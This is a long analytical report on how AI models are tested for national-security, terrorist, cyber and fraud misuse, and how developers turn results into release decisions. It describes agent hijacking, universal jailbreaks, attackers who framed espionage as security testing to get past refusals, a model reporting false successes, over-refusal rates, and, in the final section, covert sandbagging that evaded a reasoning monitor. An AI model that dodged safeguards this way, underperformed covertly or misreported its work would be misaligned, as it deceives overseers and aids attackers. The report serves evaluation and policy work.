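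This would work only while the challenges stayed hard enough, and agents have already solved all of RAND's. In its next trial, RAND could give novices an agent and ask them to attack a network that a security team is watching. Some novices would probably get further than others, and the researchers could see whether a person still adds anything when an agent does the hacking.

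## National security and military misuse, in public and in classified tests

RAND tested whether beginners could break into systems that nobody was defending. Governments also have to worry about professional spies and foreign armies, whose targets include military networks and power stations. Much of the testing for this kind of misuse is not public, and in the United States the main new test is classified.

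"National security" covers too many kinds of harm for a single test. One is espionage, which means stealing secrets, often by hacking. An attacker might also shut down infrastructure such as a power grid, disrupt a military system, build a weapon or plan a terrorist attack. Sensitive information can leak when an official types it into a chatbot, or when someone takes control of an AI agent the official is using.

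Testers use a cyber range to see whether a model can steal files from a simulated network, and AISI's Cooling Tower range applies the same kind of test to industrial equipment. Trials like Amazon's measure how much a model helps someone plan a weapons attack. To test for help with terrorist planning, testers mostly send a model harmful requests and grade its replies. That method doesn't work for leaks, because a soldier who leaks a report by asking a chatbot to shorten it hasn't made a harmful request.

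Even a good test may cover only part of the harm. For example, it may check whether a model can hack into a secret database, but a spy also needs to know which of 100,000 files are worth stealing and how to use them without revealing the theft.

### Military systems and battlefield communications

Lauren Kahn tested whether GPT-4 would help with cyber attacks on military systems. She was a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, where she studied how military AI might cause unintended conflict or escalation. She told Murgia that she hadn't expected "quite such a detailed how-to that I could fine tune". She and other security testers found the answers became considerably safer over the months of testing. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cyber requests before the launch. The national-security testers still disagreed about how safe the model was.

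Kahn's finding is about what GPT-4 would write. Murgia doesn't report that anyone tested the instructions on a realistic copy of a military system, so they may have been detailed but wrong.

Murgia also lists battlefield communications among the subjects of the exercise but gives no findings about them. The phrase could refer to three different problems, and most of the public evidence about them comes from tests of other subjects.

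**Attacks on military networks** would intercept or block messages. The closest public tests are the cyber ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy shows that a model can plan a long attack on an unfamiliar network, but Zero Energy represents a commercial research company. A military network may be cut off from the internet, depend on specialist radio equipment and have people watching it around the clock. Outside testers would struggle to build a realistic copy of one without a government's help.

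**Forged messages** might imitate an order from a commander or a report from another unit. AISI's CEO fraud scenario has the same structure but different checks. Suppose 1,000 soldiers receive a forged order and 200 believe it, but 95% of those 200 confirm an order before acting on it, so only ten would act. Asking soldiers whether the message looked genuine would give a success rate of 20%, when the real rate was 1%. Even 1% could be too high if one of the ten controlled a missile battery.

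**Soldiers might disclose secrets** to a chatbot before any attacker is involved, for example by asking it to translate a message that gives away their unit's position. To test this, a red team could give a model invented secrets and check whether it warns the user, whether the company stores the text and whether an outsider can retrieve it.

CAISI has done some work on the last of these questions with a commercial product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined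 them with a way of hijacking the agent, so a tester who assessed the software flaws and the model separately might have declared both safe.

Anthropic's 2026 tests of intelligence targeting and conventional weapons are closer to military work than anything known from the GPT-4 exercise. But they cover finding targets and developing weapons, so they don't fill the gap on communications.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

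Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that helps technology companies and governments deal with terrorists' use of the internet, published a benchmark on terrorist misuse in July 2026. In *Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's director, Hadley (2026), describes the pilot. The organisation listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models. The models, four closed and 23 open-weight, ranged from small ones with 7 billion parameters to leading commercial systems.

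Each request came in three versions, one giving a harmful purpose, one a research purpose and one no particular purpose. Each test was a single question and answer, with no jailbreaks and no second attempt after a refusal.

To measure uplift, the testers ran equivalent web searches automatically to gather what a competent person would find in a comparable time, then graded how much further the model's answer went. About a third of nearly 2,500 responses gave usable help beyond the search results. Search results are a better baseline than the expert judgement in AISI's fraud study, but if the automated search missed a document that a patient person would have found, the testers counted information that was already public as uplift.

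The models refused outright in 57% of responses. Another 15% began with a refusal or warning but then gave the content, and a careless grader could easily count these as refusals. Stating a research purpose instead of a harmful one raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same.

Refusal rates also varied by subject. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the launch press release, says that models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of requests about some other weapons. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (ways to keep a plot hidden). Developers seem to have focused their safety training on the most recognisable threats.

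The headline figure needs adjusting before it is applied to ordinary chatbots, because third parties had stripped two of the 27 models of their safety training. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model gave the same number of responses and all of their compliance counted as uplift, the rate for the other 25 models would be about 28%, which is still high. The selection also leans heavily towards open-weight models, while most of the public uses closed ones.

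Results for individual models are less certain, because each gave only about 90 responses. If a model gave usable help in a third of them, the 95% interval would extend nearly 10 percentage points on either side. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two from Mistral came last. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is probably real, but the order in the middle could easily change if the test were repeated.

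Hadley calls every figure a lower bound, since real users can rephrase a question or keep asking. This is convincing for compliance but less so for uplift, because a weak search would make the uplift figure too high, and testing a different 26 kinds of misuse could have raised or lowered it. Every request was harmful by design, so the pilot couldn't detect over-refusal.

For weapons, the testers also considered whether the answers were accurate. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine produced technically accurate material that someone could act on. Counting models that gave at least one such answer is sensible for such severe harm, but it doesn't show how often a model fails. No one measured whether a person could carry out the advice, and the laboratory trial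 with 153 novices is a good reason not to assume they could.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that in a separate test in 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent ten popular chatbots requests that included clues to the user's extremist views. Eight helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged users from violence in 76% of responses. These assistance rates are higher than Hadley's third, but they can't be compared directly because Hadley's figure counts only help beyond a web search. Both tests put Claude among the safest models, and that agreement is more informative than either ranking alone because the teams asked different questions.

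### Whether terrorism needs its own tests

GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI developers concentrate on catastrophic weapons, cyber attacks and models that act against human wishes, and give too little attention to terrorists. Hadley makes the same complaint about government testing. He says it covers cyber, biological and chemical risks and assumes that terrorism falls under one of them, but a knife attack or a plan to recruit teenagers would not.

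His organisation has recorded more than 30 cases in which people used AI to help with a real plot or attack. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, but the count doesn't show how many of those people would have lived if the attackers had only had a search engine. It also leaves out plots that failed because a chatbot gave bad advice.

Earlier in 2026, sceptics argued in CTC Sentinel, which also published Hadley's article, that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley largely agrees, but points out that an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards meets all three criteria and can be used unobserved. He is right about small models, but a leading open-weight model is too large for a home computer, so an isolated extremist would have to use a weaker one or rely on a hosting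 service that might notice him.

Hadley is most worried about people who radicalise themselves online. He argues that the danger for them may come from many small contributions over a long conversation, such as removing a doubt or taking a plan seriously, rather than from one secret instruction. This is plausible, but the pilot couldn't test it because each conversation ended after a single reply. He plans to add longer conversations. A useful version would measure whether the model makes a wavering person more or less committed, which would require a different scale from the one used to grade technical help.

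### A real espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its models for espionage. It called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring it. According to Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

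Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. The operators had presented the work as legitimate security testing and split it into small tasks. AISI and Hadley similarly found, using scripted requests, that the stated purpose strongly affected what a model would do.

Most 2025 tests would have been a poor guide to this campaign. RAND gave chatbots to novices and technical volunteers, while GTG-1002 was an organised group using an agent. Cyber ranges are closer to the conditions of the campaign, but they give the model one network at a time. If an agent had a 10% chance of getting into each of 30 organisations, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one. A tester with a single network would record a 10% success rate and might consider the model fairly harmless.

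Claude also made false claims, sometimes reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. A cyber range hides this problem because its scoring software ignores everything except the real target. But a spy has to check each claim, which takes time and may attract attention. Testers could record how many false successes a model reports for each true one.

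Several security specialists doubted parts of Anthropic's account. A common complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations could use to look for the same attackers. Outside researchers quoted by Ars Technica questioned the claim of 80–90% autonomy and asked why attackers should get so much more from these models than ordinary security workers did. They were also sceptical because few break-ins succeeded.

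The percentage is hard to interpret. If an agent makes 1,000 routine connections and a person makes five decisions about which organisation to attack and what to steal, AI has done 99.5% of the actions, but the person may have done the most important part. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that defenders need them, although reporting the misuse of its own product was unflattering. The Zero Energy results of December 2026 make a high degree of autonomy easier to believe, but they come from much newer models and can't confirm what happened in 2025.

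### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

Government testers can use secret information about attackers and defences that a company or charity doesn't have. In the United States, this work began in the Commerce Department, whose AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024. The announcement listed radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, but did not list terrorism or fraud separately.

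NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, described the taskforce in May 2026 as a group of experts from across government who give feedback on evaluations. CAISI had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones. The agreements allow testing before and after release, and in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

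Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. A spy agency with a large budget may eventually find a way past a model's refusals, or steal the model itself, so the government needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total shows that CAISI is experienced, but it doesn't show how difficult the tests were or what CAISI found.

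OpenAI's account of its work with AISI gives a better idea of what close government access can achieve. From May 2025, AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers models without some of their guardrails, let them read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its products in response, and AISI tested them again.

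By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find attacks that worked generally, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. AISI had help that an outsider wouldn't get, so its success rate would overstate the danger from most users. The exercise was designed to find weaknesses, not to estimate how often criminals would find them.

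### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. As published in the Federal Register, it gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework through which developers can have a model assessed and give the government early access. The classified process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

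The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer releases a covered model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. The public release may not immediately follow the 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

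Thirty days would be a clear improvement on the five that some outside evaluators have recently had. It is long enough to run many attempts on a cyber range and check the records by hand, but much too short for a trial like RAND's, in which people took part over about four months. Because the wording is "up to" thirty days, a developer could offer a week and still be within the framework as the order describes it.

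The order doesn't mention allied testers such as Britain's AISI. If a developer counted AISI as one of the trusted partners, American agencies would see a covered model first, and AISI would get the time left before the public release. That would matter for the UK, because AISI has published more detailed cyber results than the order requires anyone to publish.

Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold. A model that was no better at hacking but much better at planning a terrorist attack or forging military orders would not become a covered model. The order deals with other crimes through prosecution, telling the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers or to commit another crime during a break-in. A romance scammer who never hacks seems to fall outside that priority, although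 the scam is still illegal.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, has the central role. Three departments develop the benchmark, but under the order, the Director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, but it could also mean that the Director decides whether a particular model has crossed it.

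Developers don't have to take part, and the order expressly rules out using this section to create a licence or permit for new models. The Next Web argued that secret benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview still amount to a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. Whether they do probably depends on the company, since one that sells to the government, or hopes to, would find it harder to decline than one that publishes open-weight models from abroad. The open-weight company may present the greater risk, because nobody can recall its models after release.

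### What the government has kept back

The White House said it had completed the framework by the August deadline. It did not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the work was finished only weeks after rogue agents had broken into real companies.

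A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said that the government did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported the same plan. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access. Independent researchers therefore can't read the rules, although the firms whose models the government assesses can.

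CAISI's own reports may also have become less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. If so, there was at least one exception, because CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model, on 23 July. The government may have been more willing to publish the weaknesses of a foreign model than those of American ones, but a single report is weak evidence of such a policy.

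An order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the legal meaning is the same for now. That autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The renamed centre has continued to publish some of its work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions the centre developed with the company Scale AI. The questions are ambiguous, so an answer could help with either a useful material or a dangerous one. About 30 models averaged 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dual-use, and how often they answered didn't depend on whether the risk was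 high and the benefit low. FedScoop defines uplift as help beyond what the user already knows, an easier standard to meet than help beyond a web search.

On 16 October, the centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the practices apply particularly to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, the kind government evaluators often use. The practices include limiting an agent's access to the internet, preparing ways to shut it down, and starting a test only if senior leaders accept the risk.

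National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the practices define a control incident as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If an outsider hijacks the agent, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event doesn't count. The distinction helps in finding the cause, but a hospital whose systems went down would suffer either way. The practices ask organisations to report incidents to the centre and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

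The rules could change again soon. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the Director of National Intelligence will lead a new group on AI policy. The group follows a voluntary accord in which leading technology companies promised internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* says the group has 120 days from early October, or until about the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations on subjects that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches.

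### How much secrecy the tests need

A detailed account of a successful test might teach someone how to carry out the attack. Publishing the questions would also let developers train their models to pass. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that this is why governments need tests the models have never seen. If a precise threshold were public, a developer that wanted to avoid government review could aim for a score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities American agencies find hardest to defend against.

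Secrecy also makes testing mistakes harder to detect. Outsiders can allow for the router error in Zero Energy only because AISI disclosed it. If the same error occurred in a classified benchmark, only people with clearance could find it, and a model might be wrongly labeled a covered frontier model, or wrongly left unlabeled, because of a misconfigured machine. The developer might suspect an error but be unable to say so publicly.

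Testers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, as these examples show:

| Test | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons benchmark | Definitions and grading scale | The official requests and the models that judge the replies |
| DualChem | Number of questions, subjects and average accuracy | The questions |
| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent | Type of flaw, success rate and time taken to fix it | Full details of the attack |
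| Cyber benchmark under the June order | Which agencies run it and who sets the threshold | The tasks and the threshold |

The government could publish much more about its cyber benchmark without helping attackers. It could state how many tasks there are, whether the models have their safeguards on, how much computing power they may use, whether anyone defends the target, and how the testers check for cheating. These details would help outsiders judge whether a result means anything, and AISI publishes many of them about its own tests.

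Some findings also need to stay secret only until the problem is fixed. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. A bank that read the statement would learn that it should hurry its upgrades, but not which ones to do first. Naming the systems at once could have directed attackers to them. Once banks and other users have replaced those systems, there would be much less reason to withhold the names.

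In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes a way to check the benchmark while keeping it classified. She reads the order as letting the NSA both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess it independently. These centres already have staff working in secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Under her proposal, NIST would also publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because a utility or hospital currently cannot find out whether it qualifies.

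The proposal would add time to a process that allows at most 30 days. The centres Liu names already work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of the AI companies but less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. They could still find a faulty router, but if they disagreed with the NSA about the threshold, the public would probably hear about it only if the government chose to disclose it.

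## From a test result to a release decision

Even under the American framework, the developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add protections or restrict release. The developer usually compares the test results with a threshold, tests the safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and then releases, restricts or withholds the model.

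Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers use a model without safeguards, and 200 of them succeed who would otherwise have failed. If safeguards stop 95% of those 200, ten still succeed. The developer compares the 200 with its threshold, but bases the release decision on the remaining ten. It also has to estimate the damage they would do, because it might accept ten more petty scams but not ten more attacks on hospitals.

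### How Google DeepMind reaches a decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets critical capability levels and an earlier alert threshold for each, so that staff can prepare before a model reaches the critical level. The gap between the two has to be wide enough that a model doesn't pass both between assessments. If the alert came at a score of 50% and the critical level at 60%, a model that scored 49% in one assessment and 64% in the next would pass both at once. DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up.

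When a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. An internal governance body then decides whether to accept it. The assessment can cover how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and which models are already public.

Comparing a model with its competitors can change the release decision. DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a model can cross a threshold even if other companies' models are equally helpful. But DeepMind may then accept the remaining risk because a similar model with weaker safeguards is already available. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if three companies all use it, each can cite the other two's models as justification, and the total risk can grow without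 any of them being held accountable.

The April version also added a lower tier for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. This tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automated AI research and models that act against human wishes. Cyber attack has no lower tier, so a model that made medium-sized ransomware attacks much easier might not reach any level in the framework.

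### Which attacker, what help and how much harm

The thresholds for weapons say who would get the help. The ones for cyber attack mostly don't.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices | Give "meaningful assistance" in creating known severe threats |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Help develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering itself |
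| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Anyone who can set a goal | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Provide uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not specified | Provide enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

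OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. DeepMind defines its levels without any such figure.

The two cyber thresholds need different evidence. OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do without human help, so a tester can check it fairly directly by giving the model a well-protected target. DeepMind's level requires an estimate of how much extra damage attackers would do with the model's help. Suppose a model made a skilled gang ten times as productive but always needed a person to direct it. It would fall short of OpenAI's Critical level but could reach DeepMind's. It might not reach OpenAI's lower level, High, either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that High also requires automation, although AI could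 help human hackers enormously before it automates their work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. In the 2025 policy, the lower weapons threshold covered significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, and the higher one covered substantial uplift for moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic has since revised the wording on novel weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, also describes thresholds for high-stakes sabotage by models and for automated research, but none for cyber attack as such. Anthropic instead restricts cyber help through its usage policy and its vetting of security researchers.

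### Why fraud has no threshold

None of the three companies sets a capability threshold for fraud, money laundering or market abuse. They don't say why they leave out fraud specifically, but their rules on scope imply a reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. DeepMind limits its framework to risks of significant or severe harm from highly capable models and leaves other risks to Google's general safety practices.

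Fraud is plainly plausible, and its losses are at least partly measurable, but it fits the other criteria less well. Fraud is old, banks can sometimes return the money, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Older Americans reported losing $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, which is about 2% of $200 billion.

The exclusion is harder to defend for a system that could run millions of scams than for a single scam. Victims also don't always get their money back. A fraud threshold based on money stolen per pound spent would fit the evidence from Squire's marketplace test much better than a threshold for a single catastrophic event.

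Financial crime enters the frameworks indirectly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophic scenarios for cyber misuse: a major intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and the disruption of critical infrastructure. DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which a very large campaign of scams might conceivably reach. Ordinary fraud still falls under refusal tests. In tests where the model could act through tools, OpenAI reports that Astra handled requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. A poor result on refusal tests might lead to more safety training, but it wouldn't move the model to a higher capability level.

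### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

In December 2025, OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model could reach High for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The first model it handled this way was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. OpenAI classified it as High as a precaution and applied the safeguards without first establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

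The next change came about six months later. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release.

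On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its evidence included the following:

- Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may have been inflated by flaws it had seen in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
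- In a test of 22 pieces of software like those that contain and protect OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke into ten and GPT-5.6 Sol into one.
- Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that the test version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.
- It also built a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

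In the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. The threshold concerns what a model can do without human help, so a success that depended on an expert's hints would have been much weaker evidence.

The finding still required judgement. One way to reach Critical is to exploit "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a browser and an operating system are only two. When the outside evaluator Irregular tested Astra, it found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases but, according to OpenAI's system card, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used those results to argue against it. OpenAI chose the classification that required more protection, which was probably sensible because capability tests can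 miss what a model could do with more time or better tools.

### What OpenAI released, and to whom

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September despite its Critical classification. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards, and the company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

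OpenAI gave other customers a model that refuses more requests, and for accounts that seem risky, it makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests. OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or stop the task. It warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

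Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that limiting access hinders agencies and companies that want to find their own weaknesses before a criminal does. If 1,000 organisations could use the full model safely and only 50 get early access, the other 950 must use weaker tools. Vetting lets more of them in as the programme grows, but a criminal can steal a vetted user's account, which is one of the threats OpenAI plans for.

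The Astra decision also changed when the process starts. Developers could previously leave most of these questions until shortly before launch. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, because an unreleased model can cause harm if someone steals it or if it attacks other systems during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was rewriting the framework. Much of the framework dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the protections into three stages: research, internal use and public release.

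### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

A model can provide alarming help and still fall below a developer's threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

These statements are compatible because a well-resourced group might work faster with the model's help and still be unable to make a new kind of weapon. In a hypothetical case, a model gives a team a large uplift in speed by cutting a project from ten months to six, but no uplift in producing the weapon, because the team gets stuck at the same final step with or without it.

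However, Anthropic had revised this threshold on 26 May, only weeks before the judgement, which invites suspicion. Anthropic said the purpose was to "better track the threat model of concern". A clearer definition can make a decision more accurate, but a company could also use a revision to keep a model below the threshold. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the revision, so outsiders can at least compare the wording. It would also help if developers reported the result under both the old and new definitions whenever a threshold changes shortly before a major release.

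OpenAI and Anthropic also dealt with uncertainty differently. OpenAI tightened its controls when it couldn't rule out Critical, before making a finding. Anthropic acknowledged significant uplift but found that its higher threshold hadn't been crossed. The two companies were judging different risks under different definitions, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was less careful. It does show that a model can stay below a threshold and still provide significant uplift.

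### How testers measure safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer needs to know how hard it is to access. Testers try to defeat the refusals, filters and monitoring, and record how often they succeed and how much work it takes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends detailed threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. Developers can then check whether the safeguards block the replies that would help the attacker most, which may be only a few in a long conversation.

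Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures are not estimates of the risk to the public, because OpenAI chose the requests for their difficulty and tested the model without its other safeguards. OpenAI also tests Astra against automated attackers that adapt to its replies, and counts the defence as successful only if it resists every attempt allowed.

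Additional safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate filter catches 90% of harmful answers. Only 1% of harmful requests get through both if the failures are unrelated, but 10% do if the same trick defeats both. OpenAI says it trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from the filters to make shared weaknesses less likely.

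The time experts need to break a model's safeguards is often more informative than its refusal rate. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak drew out prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. Developing it took six hours of expert work, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that OpenAI's fix worked.

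Six hours is very little time for an organised group, although few criminals have AISI's expertise. If the person who found the jailbreak shared it and 100 people used it, the time spent finding it would average less than four minutes per user. A developer therefore needs to know how quickly it can detect and block a jailbreak as well as how long an expert takes to find one.

Stronger refusals can also block honest users. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled 0.2% of severe requests unsafely, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it wrongly refused about 22 harmless requests in every 1,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 11. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff for biological weapons. It might be a bad one for fraud, where each harmful answer does less damage and many more people ask innocent questions.

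### Refusals and hidden ability

Safeguards can also distort the earlier capability test, because a model may refuse to answer the questions. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and experts' consensus answers score 80%. Astra scored 63%, apparently below that threshold. But it had refused about 16 questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Its real score could be anywhere between the two, so whether it reaches the threshold depends on how the tester treats the refusals.

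Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it measures the model's ability poorly. Running the same questions on a version trained not to refuse would measure it better. OpenAI did this in some of its tests for the higher biological threshold, and Astra fell short of that threshold on all four current tests.

A harder problem is that a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection as well, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging if Astra attempted it.

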